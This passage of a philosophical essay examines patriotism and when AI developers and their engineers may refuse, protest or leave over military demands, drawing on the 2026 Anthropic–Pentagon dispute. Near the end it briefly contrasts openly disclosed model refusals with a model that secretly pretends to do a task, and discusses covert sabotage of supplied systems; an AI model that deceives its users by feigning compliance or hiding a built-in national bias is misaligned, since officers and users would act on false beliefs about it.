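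Gomberg would count everyone equally, so he would oppose supplying the model at 40 and might accept it at 200. Keller thinks that if people must be patriotic, their patriotism should be "ironic", something they can switch off when matters become serious. Keller would have reason to question the figures. Officials who love their country may underestimate how often its weapons hit the wrong target, as Fussell's infantrymen overrated its tanks. Engineers may be just as biased about their company's model. The army and the company should therefore have the model tested by people who aren't especially loyal to either.

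### Trump's and Amodei's appeals

When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he accused Anthropic of endangering troops and national security. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview that Amodei gave to CBS News soon afterwards. Amodei said that his company had done everything "for the sake of this country" and had drawn its two limits because crossing them would be "contrary to American values". On this view, it can be American to dissent from the government.

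If Trump meant that a patriotic company gives the army whatever it lawfully asks for, he was relying on something close to Decatur's toast. Even MacIntyre's account wouldn't support him, because it leaves a government's policies open to criticism. An official might argue that MacIntyre's point about soldiers also applies to their suppliers, since an army can't fight if someone else's conscience decides how it may use its tools. But a company that states its limits before signing a contract is unlike a soldier who stops to reconsider the war mid-battle.

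A moderate patriot would take the charge about troops more seriously, because someone with special concern for her compatriots should care a great deal whether a usage restriction gets soldiers killed. Amodei said that the limits left 98 or 99 per cent of the military's uses untouched and that he knew of no user who had run into them. But he was defending his own company, and a restriction that has caused no trouble so far could still do so in a larger war. An autonomous weapon that makes mistakes can also kill the soldiers who rely on it. Trump created a risk for troops too when he ordered the military, hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, to start replacing a tool it depended on.

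Amodei's reply combined two kinds of patriotism. When he spoke of defending the country from "autocratic adversaries", he expressed a moderate patriot's ordinary concern for its safety. His appeal to American values sounds more like Primoratz's ethical patriotism, or like loyalty to MacIntyre's national project. The limit on autonomous weapons needed neither appeal. Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that current models are too unpredictable, an objection any patriot can make, and he added that Anthropic was "not categorically against" such weapons.

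The limit on surveillance depended more on values, but it protected only Americans. A moderate patriot could defend this difference in treatment by saying that a government has more power over its own citizens and could use what it learns about them to stay in office. An ethical patriot would also ask how her country was affecting the privacy of people abroad.

MacIntyre thought Americans had long confused their country's cause with the cause of morality. They learned to love America as their own and to believe that it stood for principles every rational person should accept. Amodei's phrase "American values" could express either idea. If mass surveillance is wrong because it threatens everyone's freedom, a French engineer has the same reason as an American to refuse to help with it. But if it is wrong because it betrays America in particular, Amodei has to know what America really stands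 for, and Trump also claimed to be defending America.

Keller's objection applies to dissidents as much as to people who support the government, because a dissident who appeals to her country's true values has a motive to overlook evidence that the country doesn't hold them, such as the NSA's secret collection of phone records. Callan's reply helps Amodei here, as long as Amodei is describing what Americans could still choose to become and not what they have always been.

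*Picture Held Us Captive* (2026) argues that the language of patriotism has no fixed meaning, so anyone can use it to subvert conventional views. That helps explain how Trump and Amodei could both use it, but it doesn't establish which of them served the country better. Amodei acknowledged that a private company can't keep deciding such questions and that Congress will have to set the limits.

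## Civic and identity-based attachment to a country

Trump and Amodei could both claim to be defending America partly because people who love the same country can love different things about it. Civic attachment is attachment to a country through its political institutions and principles, such as free elections and independent courts. Identity-based attachment is attachment through shared culture, history, language or descent. Many people have both. The two give an engineer different reasons to help or oppose her government, and a colleague from abroad may be able to share one more easily than the other.

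### Loving a constitution

The best-known civic view comes from West Germany, where the Nazis had made national pride hard to defend. The political philosopher Dolf Sternberger coined the term "constitutional patriotism" in the late 1970s, and Jürgen Habermas later reworked the idea and made it famous. In *Seven Ways to Misunderstand Constitutional Patriotism*, Müller (2009) defines it as the view that political attachment should centre on the norms and values of a liberal democratic constitution and, less directly, on the institutions that put them into practice.

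Müller's constitutional patriotism is loyalty to a constitutional culture rather than to a document. That culture includes citizens' arguments about what a government may do to people, which take place in Britain and Israel even though neither has a single written constitution. The American civil rights movement, one of his examples, used the country's principles to attack its laws. Attachment to a political system doesn't count merely because the system has lasted. An engineer in Hangzhou who is loyal to Party rule isn't a constitutional patriot, though one who demands the free speech that China's constitution promises might be.

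In *For Love of Country* (1995), Maurizio Viroli sought a warmer civic patriotism by reviving an older republican idea of patriotism as love of a people's common liberty and of the institutions that protect it. Liberty in this tradition means not living at the mercy of someone else's will. Suppose an official gets an AI model that can read everyone's messages, and he promises never to misuse it. Viroli's patriot would object even if he kept his promise, because people's privacy would depend on his goodwill. She would object partly out of affection for the particular people who won that liberty and now share it with her.

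### Loving a people

In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller named five features that together distinguish a nation from other groups. Its members believe that they belong together and accept commitments to one another. They see their community as having a long past and a future. The nation acts collectively, for instance through a parliament or an army. It has a homeland. A distinct public culture sets it apart from its neighbours. This culture includes political principles and ordinary expectations, such as that people will queue for a bus and fill in their tax returns honestly.

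The list doesn't include common descent. Suppose 160 of the imagined company's 400 employees are foreign nationals and another 60 are citizens who immigrated. If belonging to the nation required local ancestors, at most 180 employees could belong. If it requires joining in the public culture, the 60 immigrant citizens can belong too, and so can any of the 160 foreign nationals who settle in the country and take part in its life.

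Yael Tamir's *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) combines national attachment with personal freedom. She argued that people need a culture in which to make their choices, but may criticise that culture or leave it for another. She also thought liberals already rely on national ideas they seldom defend. For example, they let most people acquire citizenship by birth, and tax the rich to help poor compatriots before much poorer foreigners.

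### Why this constitution?

An engineer who loves free elections and independent courts can find them in Canada as well as in the United States, so civic attachment, like the natural duty to support just institutions, may not tie her to one country. Müller replies that constitutional patriotism is about how people who already have a country should think about their allegiance to it, not how people without one should choose. He adds that each people interprets general principles through its own history, which is why Germany bans Nazi symbols that American law protects. But he admits that his theory can't be used to decide where borders should run.

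Critics also doubt that anyone makes sacrifices for abstract values. Müller answers that people make sacrifices for their families, but a nation isn't a family, and nobody has shown that national culture inspires more sacrifice than principles do. He thinks people who willingly serve or pay taxes may do so out of a sense of fair play. But fair play doesn't require an engineer to do more than her share.

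In *Liberal Loyalty*, which Lea Ypi reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Anna Stilz argues that citizens are tied to their own country by what they do together. Her example is Sally from Toronto, who owes taxes to Canada but not to the United States. Stilz follows Kant in arguing that people's rights are too vague to settle disputes until a state defines them, and Rousseau in requiring that the state be democratic. Citizens who define their rights together are like the players in an orchestra. Each may love music in general, but playing together gives them duties to one another that they don't owe to players in other orchestras.

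Ypi objects that few people choose their state the way players choose their orchestra. Stilz answers that strangers near a fire must help one another to rescue people, though none of them chose the group. Ypi thinks we can learn little from an emergency about ordinary life in a reasonably just state. She also asks why citizens who support their institutions because of universal values shouldn't support better institutions elsewhere. Stilz allows emigration, but this makes loyalty look more like a matter of consent.

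The orchestra comparison withstands part of this criticism. A violinist who may join a better orchestra next year still has to play in this Friday's concert. But her obligation covers the piece the players agreed to perform and does not extend to whatever the conductor asks for after the concert. Similarly, Stilz's account supports obeying democratic laws much more strongly than accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. Stilz also holds that people should share institutions with those whom their actions regularly affect. Ypi points out that such people may live across a border, and a developer's actions affect people almost everywhere.

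### Exclusion and invention

A shared national identity can exclude people even when it isn't defined by ancestry. In *Comments on Bernard Yack, Nationalism and the Moral Psychology of Community*, Miller argues that members of a nation have to agree about its defining events. For example, an American must think the Revolution was justified, and a Briton must take pride in Britain having stood alone against Hitler in 1940. In his view, those who disagree give up some of their national identity. Miller would let them express their disagreement, and he accepts that the required beliefs change over time. But an official deciding who may work on a secret AI model could use such beliefs as a test and exclude people who don't hold them.

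Leaders can also manufacture a shared identity. In "The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite", his longer review of Karp and Zamiska's book for *American Affairs*, Tanner Greer writes that before the Civil War, prominent Americans saw themselves as leaders of their states rather than of the nation. The war brought the northern elites together, and industrial families then used boarding schools and universities to give their sons a common upbringing. Well into the 1870s, more than 70 per cent of Harvard's students came from New England, but by 1880 applicants were taking its entrance test as far away as California.

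An attachment can be genuine even if somebody set out to create it, just as two people can become close friends after a colleague arranges for them to meet. Miller argues in *On Nationality* that an identity deserves respect when people have been free to debate it, and much less when a government has imposed it by censoring the alternatives. By that standard, a textbook that invites students to debate the Revolution is better than one that requires them to admire it.

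Civic attachment excludes people too. Brubaker (2004), in *Ethnicity without Groups*, points out that citizenship keeps most of humanity out of rich and peaceful countries, and probably does more to preserve unfair inequality than ethnic exclusion. Political creeds also create outsiders. The French revolutionaries cast out nobles and priests they saw as opponents, and in the 1950s American anti-communists hunted for disloyal citizens.

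The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen was one of their victims. He had come from China to study in the United States, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and applied for American citizenship. In 1950 officials accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years before he left for China, where he led the missile programme. Müller replies to such worries that a constitution's own values give people grounds to resist persecution. He is right, and American courts did restrain some of the anti-communist measures, but only after Qian had left.

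### Civic nations have cultures

Some critics reject the contrast between civic and identity-based attachment. The political theorist Bernard Yack (2012) calls the purely civic nation a myth. He argues that people who agree on a constitution already have some idea of who "we" are, which comes from a history they didn't choose. In 1990, West Germans united with East Germans rather than with Czechs, although the Czechs had just won the same freedoms.

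Brubaker argues that the contrast between civic and ethnic nations is unclear because culture doesn't fit neatly into either category. If "ethnic" refers only to descent, few nations are ethnic, and nearly all the others must count as civic. If "ethnic" includes culture, almost every nation is ethnic, including France and the United States. During the French Revolution, the Abbé Grégoire wanted to abolish regional dialects so that all citizens could understand one another and hold public office. His aim was civic, but the policy forced people to give up part of their culture. Brubaker prefers to ask whether people think of their nation as belonging to the existing state, as most French people do, or as separate from it, as Catalan nationalists do.

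These are good reasons not to sort whole countries into civic and ethnic ones. But a person can still have both civic and identity-based reasons for her attachment, and she can find out which matter more to her by asking what would end it. If her country became a dictatorship but kept its language, songs and holidays, she might still love it, as Zarah Ghahramani still loved Iran in prison. That would mean her attachment is at least partly identity-based. If she would instead feel that her country was gone, her attachment is mainly civic.

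### When leaders fail the country

A government that ignores court judgments or cancels an election attacks what a civic patriot loves. Her loyalty therefore gives her a reason to resist it, for instance by warning the public, giving evidence in court or withholding her help. If officials asked the imagined company to help them find and silence election monitors, its engineers could refuse out of loyalty to the state's institutions. They would have much less reason to resist a foolish tariff, because it would not change the constitution.

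People whose attachment to a country is based on identity may feel bound to show solidarity even when the government's policy is bad. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (Dessauer, 2025), a sympathetic review of Karp and Zamiska's book, uses Israel as an example. For nine months in 2023, tens of thousands of Israelis demonstrated each week against changes to the courts that they thought would lead to authoritarian rule, and some reservists stopped serving. After Hamas attacked on 7 October, 360,000 reservists reported for duty, including many from technology companies.

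Dessauer attributes this to national solidarity, which was surely part of it. But the law also required reservists to serve when the army called them up, and people who love only their neighbours would defend them too. The protests fit constitutional patriotism well, even though Israel has no single written constitution. Dessauer thinks the reservists' earlier refusals weakened Israel's defences. He gives no evidence, but civic resistance can have that effect, and someone who cares about her compatriots should take it into account.

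Attachment to a people can also turn someone against its leaders. In June 1940 Charles de Gaulle broke with the French government because it was seeking an armistice with Germany. He thought it was abandoning France; he didn't accuse it of violating the constitution. A French military court sentenced him to death in his absence. An engineer could similarly conclude that officials who sell secrets to a rival, or turn soldiers on part of their own people, have betrayed the nation.

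Judges can rule, sometimes wrongly, on whether an official has broken the constitution, but no court decides who has betrayed a nation, and anyone can claim to speak for its people. Hegseth made such a claim when he accused Anthropic of betrayal.

### The researcher from abroad

A researcher from Toronto who works in San Francisco on a visa can care about American courts and free speech as much as anyone born there. She obeys the laws and pays taxes, but she can't vote, so on Stilz's account she takes only a limited part in the practice that creates special loyalty among citizens. She has good civic reasons not to undermine American institutions, but weaker ones to volunteer for the country's defence.

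Yack and Miller disagree about what belonging to a nation requires. Yack describes an American in Paris who speaks better French than some natives and knows more of the country's history. He doesn't count her as French, because she learned it all at American universities. Miller replies that what she lacks is a commitment to protecting French culture and carrying it forward. If she became a citizen in order to campaign against Qatari buyers taking Impressionist paintings, he says, she would be well on the way to becoming French. On Miller's view, the researcher from Toronto can become American by making the country's future her concern.

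Citizenship is a poor guide to a person's attachment to a country. Enrico Fermi ran the world's first nuclear reactor for the American bomb project in December 1942, when he was still an Italian citizen and Italy had been at war with the United States for a year. The June directive, which barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models, would have treated someone like Fermi as a foreign recipient.

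Descent is an even worse guide to loyalty. Suppose the researcher comes from Hangzhou and has become an American citizen. Chinese leaders appeal to the "sons and daughters of the Chinese nation" at home and abroad. If descent created loyalty, China would keep a claim on her even after she swore allegiance to the United States. An American official who distrusts her because of her ancestry accepts the same theory. He may reasonably worry that Chinese agents will threaten her parents, but that is a reason to ask about her circumstances and offer her protection, not to doubt her commitment.

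### The citizen abroad

An American engineer who takes a job with a developer in Paris can keep both her civic and her identity-based attachment to the United States. She can vote by post, and protest if her president defies the courts. If war threatens people at home, her bond with them may be a reason to return and help. According to Stilz, emigrants either give up their old citizenship or show a lasting connection to both countries, so the engineer may end up with civic duties to two states.

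These duties conflict if France forbids the export of her employer's model and the American army wants it. Her citizenship gives the army no claim on the French company's property. She may argue publicly for selling the model to the Americans, or resign and work for them. She must not copy the weights and take them home, because she promised to protect them and lives under French law. Most Americans would see that this is wrong if a French engineer took Anthropic's weights to France.

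### The company with users everywhere

Identity-based attachment suits a company poorly because a company has no ancestors or childhood memories, though its founders may feel such attachment themselves. A company can commit to civic principles, such as refusing to help any government rig an election. That commitment would protect voters at home and reassure customers abroad, but it isn't specific to one country. To be a civic patriot, a company also has to support its own country's institutions, for example by backing independent inspection of the models that the army buys.

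An American AI company with 400 employees, 160 of them foreign nationals, can reasonably require all its staff to obey the law, keep the model weights safe and declare conflicts of interest. The foreign nationals don't need to feel American to do these things, and the company can't reasonably require it of them. The company also owes users honesty about any national preference in its model. If it trained the model to favour American interests in trade negotiations, a French official who asked the model for advice would have a right to know.

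### A national culture for Silicon Valley

Besides their argument about debt, Karp and Zamiska argue that the technology industry needs a shared national culture. They write that its founders treated their companies as "existing essentially outside the country" that made them possible. They want engineers to help define a "national project" of what the country is and what it stands for, and they think AI makes this urgent. They think a commitment to individual rights and fairness is necessary but not a sufficient account of what holds the community together. In its summary, Palantir complains that Western countries have avoided defining national cultures for the sake of inclusivity, and asks, "But inclusion into what?"

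In *Why Nationalism* (2019), Tamir worried that educated people who can work anywhere had drifted away from compatriots who can't. Many AI researchers fit that description. Brubaker's *In the Name of the Nation* (2004) offers a qualified defence of inclusive American nationalism because it can strengthen citizenship and support for helping the poor. But these arguments concern a whole population, and they don't show that engineers need a common national culture before they can work on defence.

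Greer, who also wants a patriotic technological elite, complains in American Affairs that the book calls for national values without naming any. It doesn't explain how an "immigrant-heavy industry" could come to identify with the nation, and it takes no side in the dispute over H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need. Its one concrete proposal for keeping talented people attached to the nation is a core curriculum in the Western tradition at leading universities. Greer objects that reading Plato and Homer did not stop Senator John Calhoun from defending slavery and the power of states to defy national laws.

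The old elite that Greer holds up as a model was bound together by war, boarding schools and marriage, and it drew mostly on a few northeastern families and their friends. An industry that recruits from Toronto, Bangalore and Beijing can't copy this without losing many of its best people. Econlib similarly questions what role Karp and Zamiska's plan for a partnership of engineers and politicians would leave for everyone else. A culture isn't national unless nurses and farmers have as much say in it as software executives.

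In *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, Barthold (2025) objects that the book takes liberal limits on power for granted just as the American government is attacking them. He writes that to those who believe in liberal democracy, "the lines we will not cross are everything." The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic a year later partly supports him. Both sides wanted to defend the country but disagreed about the limits, and a stronger sense of national purpose would not have settled that disagreement.

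Palantir also says that some cultures have produced "wonders" while others are "regressive and harmful". Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, mostly agrees with the company about America's achievements but ridicules its claims about culture. He doesn't argue against those claims, though doing so isn't hard. People can condemn a practice, such as forced marriage, wherever it occurs, without ranking whole cultures. A culture's rank is also no basis for judging a particular engineer, who may have left her country because she hated the practice.

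According to Dessauer, Karp and Zamiska want a new Manhattan Project. The original relied on Fermi and many other scientists who had grown up in Europe and shared their American colleagues' fear of Germany rather than their national culture. Dessauer also notes that a full account of the shared vision would have had to address civil disobedience, and he asks when, if ever, refusing to cooperate with the government is patriotic. For constitutional patriots, refusing is patriotic at least when officials want help breaking the constitution.

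## When a developer may refuse

A developer can easily justify refusing to help officials break the constitution. More often, the demand is lawful, or might be, but the developer thinks it is wrong. Suppose the army wants the imagined company to adapt its model to search the messages of everyone in a border province for signs of disloyalty. The company could decline the contract or campaign against the plan. If the government ordered it to do the work, the company could openly disobey. It could also try to leave the country, or deliver the model after secretly making it miss most of what the army wants to find.

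Declining to sell a model needs the least justification, provided the company has no duty to sell. Public dissent needs little more, as long as the company tells the truth and keeps genuine military secrets. To refuse an order, the company has to show that the wrong of complying outweighs whatever duty it has to obey. Leaving may be lawful, but it can harm people who depend on the company. Secretly changing the model is the hardest to justify, because the army will act on a false belief about what the model can do. In general, a response needs more justification the more it interferes with other people and the less chance it gives them to answer.

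### Disobeying in the open

Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, distinguished two ways of openly disobeying the law in a mostly just society. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to principles of justice that the majority already holds, and they accept the penalty to show that they are sincere. Conscientious refusal means not complying with a direct order. The person who refuses may have no hope of persuading anyone, and her reasons may be religious.

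Rawls set three conditions for civil disobedience. The injustice should be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. Ordinary appeals should have failed. And if many groups have equally good complaints, they should limit their protests so that together they don't undermine a just constitution. Conscientious refusal often can't wait for appeals. A soldier whose officer tells him to shoot prisoners needn't obey while he appeals to a higher authority, because he has a duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice".

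Anthropic did neither of these things in 2026. No law required it to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it obeyed the June order while objecting publicly. If it had kept serving foreign customers in protest, it would have struggled to meet Rawls's conditions, because a few weeks without a model isn't a clear violation of anyone's basic liberties and the company hadn't yet gone to court. But if the company were ordered to sift the province's messages, it could refuse at once, because it would be doing the wrong itself.

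Accepting the penalty is also weaker evidence of sincerity when a company does it. A company that pays a $10 million fine to keep $100 million in foreign sales may be buying permission to break the law. Managers who risked prison would give better evidence.

Joseph Raz thought that people in a liberal state have no right to civil disobedience, because the law already lets them take part in politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* adds that he still thought particular acts could be justified. A large developer has less reason than most citizens to complain that it is shut out of politics, since it can hire lobbyists and reporters print what its chief executive says. On Raz's view, an engineer in Hangzhou would have a right to civil disobedience, because her state denies her the ordinary means of protest.

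The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee bases the right on sincere conviction instead, so it exists in liberal states too. In *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience* (2012), she disputes many liberals' view that a private objector deserves more protection than a protester who wants to change policy. She also thinks people who hide their disobedience give others reason to doubt how serious they are.

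### Whether a company can have a conscience

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, argued in March 2026 that this made Anthropic a kind of corporate conscientious objector. He thinks the Religious Freedom Restoration Act might protect it. That law lets the government burden someone's religious practice only if it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means.

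His main precedent is *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores, objected on religious grounds to some contraceptives, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government couldn't make the company's health insurance cover them. Anthropic has no religion in the usual sense, but during the Vietnam War the court treated deep moral objections to killing as religious, even for a man who had crossed out the word "religion" on his draft form. It later sided with a Jehovah's Witness who left his factory job rather than make tank turrets, although other members of his faith saw nothing wrong with the work.

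Anthropic objects only to some military uses, and it objects to autonomous weapons only while they are unreliable. May is right that such an objection can still be moral, even though it depends on what the technology can do and so sounds more like an engineer's judgement than a matter of conscience. He cites John Ford, a Jesuit who in 1944 accepted precision bombing but condemned the bombing of whole cities. May's legal argument is weaker because it relies on the Hobby Lobby ruling, which the court limited to closely held companies. One family controlled Hobby Lobby, whereas Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and they may not share its managers' convictions.

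A deeper objection is that recognizing a firm's conscience gives its managers power over other people. Hobby Lobby had more than 13,000 employees, many of whom didn't share the owners' beliefs but stood to lose part of their insurance. The majority replied that the government could provide the coverage in another way. Anthropic's refusal imposed much less on its staff. But if companies had a general right of conscience, a developer could invoke it to avoid a compulsory safety test, or to cut off customers whose politics its managers disliked. May acknowledges that even the government's opponents might worry about expanding such rights.

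List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible for its choices. This gives a company a reason not to do wrong, but it doesn't show that the company has the inner life that makes it cruel to force a person to act against her deepest convictions. Managers do have such convictions, and they can resign over them. A company would do better to defend a refusal by explaining whom the demand would harm than by appealing to its conscience, which outsiders can't examine.

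A company's principles may also change. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* notes that Google has removed language about weapons from its AI principles. Strover (2026) sees no hero in the February dispute in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, partly because Claude was already part of Palantir products. She wants democratic institutions to set lasting limits, so the public doesn't have to rely on any company's ethics.

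### What employees may do

An engineer has a conscience in the ordinary sense. If she refuses a task, the army usually loses little, because a colleague can do it. She owes her employer honest work and confidentiality, but she hasn't promised to do whatever its customers want.

Many such refusals together can change a company's policy, as Google's staff showed over Project Maven in 2018. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. By early March 2026, nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff of the two companies also filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit.

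In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) accepts that the government may drop a contract whose terms it dislikes, but not that it may attack Anthropic's other business. Irpan thought signing might limit future jobs, but asked what the point of building a career was if one never spent any of it on one's beliefs.

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 were directors or vice presidents. The employees argued that Google couldn't see what the military did with its AI on isolated networks. That is a good reason to object before the work starts, since engineers who can't see abuses can't protest them later. Four days after the letter, the Department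 of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Because engineers know how models fail, they have a duty to warn people about those failures. But as Darwall's example of the financial adviser suggests, this knowledge doesn't give them the authority to decide. The signatories left the decision to their employer. They asked it to refuse, and it went ahead anyway.

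Others resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the company's Pentagon deal and said that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". A Google director resigned in June, as *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) describes. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left because of existing military contracts, not because she feared an AI apocalypse.

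In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice". He thought loyalty leads people to stay and fight, but warned that voice can fail when the most valuable members leave. Suppose 60 of the imagined company's 400 employees oppose the army contract, and its managers would reconsider if 50 objected. If 15 resign quietly, only 45 are left to object. Kalinowski's resignation was partly voice, because she gave her reasons in public. An engineer who objects to a contract will often do more good by staying and arguing, at least until staying means working on it herself.

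Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the 1,200 employees of DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union, whose organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Such a right is easier to defend than a staff veto over contracts. Many hospitals let doctors opt out of performing abortions as long as another doctor is available, and Google could similarly give military work to willing engineers. If hardly anyone were willing, Google couldn't fulfil the contract, but each engineer would have controlled only her own work.

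### Rotblat, Franck and Fuchs

Three physicists who worked on the atomic bomb acted on their doubts in different ways. Joseph Rotblat, who was Polish, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

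Rotblat owed the Allies the secrecy he had promised and kept, but he didn't owe them more work, because he had joined to stop a German bomb and there wasn't going to be one. It is harder to say what he owed his colleagues, some of whom might have left too if they had known what he knew. Because he stayed silent, his departure didn't endanger the project, but it also changed almost nothing.

James Franck stayed and objected. He had joined on condition that he could give a senior official his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945, he and six colleagues in Chicago sent the Secretary of War a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race. Five days later, four senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they knew of no demonstration likely to end the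 war.

Franck's group owed officials its honest judgement and was owed a serious hearing in return. It isn't clear that the group got one, because historians don't know whether the secretary ever read the report. Still, a developer could copy Franck's condition with a clause in its military contract that lets it raise concerns with a named official. Such a clause would not give the developer the "approval role" that Michael feared.

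Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had become a British subject, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In 1950 a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. He had promised secrecy to the country that took him in, and his colleagues relied on that promise. He could argue that the Soviet Union was an ally at the time and that an American monopoly was dangerous. Niels Bohr had a similar worry about an arms race, but in 1944 he tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb project.

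Neither Bohr's failure nor Fuchs's own sincerity entitled Fuchs to decide alone, for everyone, that Stalin should have the bomb. The people who would have to live with the result couldn't object, and nobody could take the secret back. Edward Snowden also broke the law in secret, but he gave his documents to journalists and then explained himself publicly, so voters could judge both him and the NSA. An engineer who secretly sends a model's weights to a foreign government would be doing what Fuchs did.

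### Whether a developer could leave

Hirschman was puzzled that Americans found leaving America "peculiarly unthinkable", when their country owes its existence to people leaving Europe. For a developer, leaving may also be impossible. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and that the president could stop most of this without asking Congress. Export controls could keep the chips in the country. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers unusual foreign threats, could block the payments and the transfer of model weights.

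A frontier developer couldn't leave America unnoticed, because it would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. If its staff left everything behind and started again abroad, they would have trouble buying new chips, and any bank that wanted to do business in America would avoid them. Redwood Research expects the government to block even a move to an allied country.

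This is a forecast, and courts might limit what the government can do. They ruled against the tariffs President Trump imposed under the same emergency law, though Redwood Research thinks that case was different because tariffs are taxes. But if the forecast is roughly right, developers can't restrain their government by threatening to leave. A state that stops them from leaving has a stronger duty to let them criticise it and challenge its orders in court. Judge Lin's protection of Anthropic's speech therefore matters more if the company can't leave.

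Moving abroad might not free a developer from government demands. If Anthropic moved to Paris to escape the Pentagon, French officials could make the same demands. A developer can more easily refuse all military work or stop training the kind of model that armies want. Its staff can also leave the country one by one, and Redwood Research thinks they could probably take their own money with them. A government would need a far better reason to stop them than to keep the chips, because it would be confining people who had done nothing wrong.

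### Secretly changing a system

If an engineer secretly altered a system that her company supplies to the government, soldiers would rely on abilities the system no longer had, and some could die, including soldiers who had nothing to do with the policy she opposed. She might think of the change as a quieter kind of refusal, but if she had misjudged the policy, nobody could correct her, because nobody would know what she had done. She also couldn't be sure how the army would use the system later, so a change meant to protect dissidents might keep it from detecting a planned bombing.

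Her secret would endanger other developers too. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because she found no sign that it would sabotage its product. One proven case of sabotage would make officials' suspicions about the next company much more reasonable. The public would also be subject to a choice it knew nothing about, as it would be with a hidden loyalty.

Secrecy can still be justified. Rawls gives covert violations of a fugitive slave law as an example of "conscientious evasion." People who hid runaway slaves had to do so secretly, because telling the authorities would have sent the slaves back to their owners. Some prisoners whom Nazi Germany forced to build weapons sabotaged them, and hardly anyone blames the prisoners. Open refusal would probably have meant death, and the weapons served a murderous regime. These justifications don't apply to an engineer who can resign and whose company can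 sue the government.

Building a restriction into a model isn't sabotage if the developer tells the buyer about it. When a model openly refuses a task, the officer using it can look for another way to get it done, whereas a model that pretends to do the task deceives her. Katsas counted Claude's built-in refusals as a supply risk, which may be fair from a buyer's point of view, but building them in is morally quite different from supplying the "poisoned" version that the government's lawyers feared.

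### When someone else will do the work

Even open refusal may seem pointless if a less careful rival takes the contract. Other companies stepped in after Google and Anthropic each refused. Suppose the army wants a targeting system that would wrongly kill 100 civilians a year if the imagined company built it and 150 if a careless rival did. If the company refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival builds it and a 20 per cent chance that the army drops the plan. On average, refusing then leads to 120 deaths a year (0.8 × 150), 20 more than accepting.

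This is a serious reason to accept, and a company that ignores it may be putting its reputation before other people's lives. But whether accepting leads to fewer deaths depends on how likely the rival is to step in. If the refusal encourages the rival's own engineers to object, and the chance falls to 60 per cent, refusing leads to 90 deaths, ten fewer than accepting. The company is also a poor judge of whether it is the careful one, since any developer that wants a contract can convince itself that it is. And care helps only with what a developer controls, so a company that can't see how the army uses its model on a classified network may do little better than the rival.

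If every developer reasons this way, they will all accept work that each of them thinks is wrong. In the letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, Google and OpenAI staff tried to prevent this by urging their executives to "stand together". But companies that agreed not to sell might break competition law, and an army that no developer would supply would have good reason to complain about the power of unelected companies. A law against the use would bind every developer and avoid both problems.

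Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. In Bernard Williams's original story, George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that George's convictions were part of who he was, so nobody could expect him to set them aside whenever acting on them would lead to a worse outcome. This is a better defence for an engineer than for a company, which has no such self to protect. Even for an engineer, it seems weaker when refusing would cost many lives.

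The objection that refusing is pointless because another company will do the work also weakens officials' accusation of betrayal. If another company will do the work just as well, the refusal has hardly endangered the troops. If no other company can, refusing isn't pointless, because a developer that believes the work is wrong has a better chance of preventing it.
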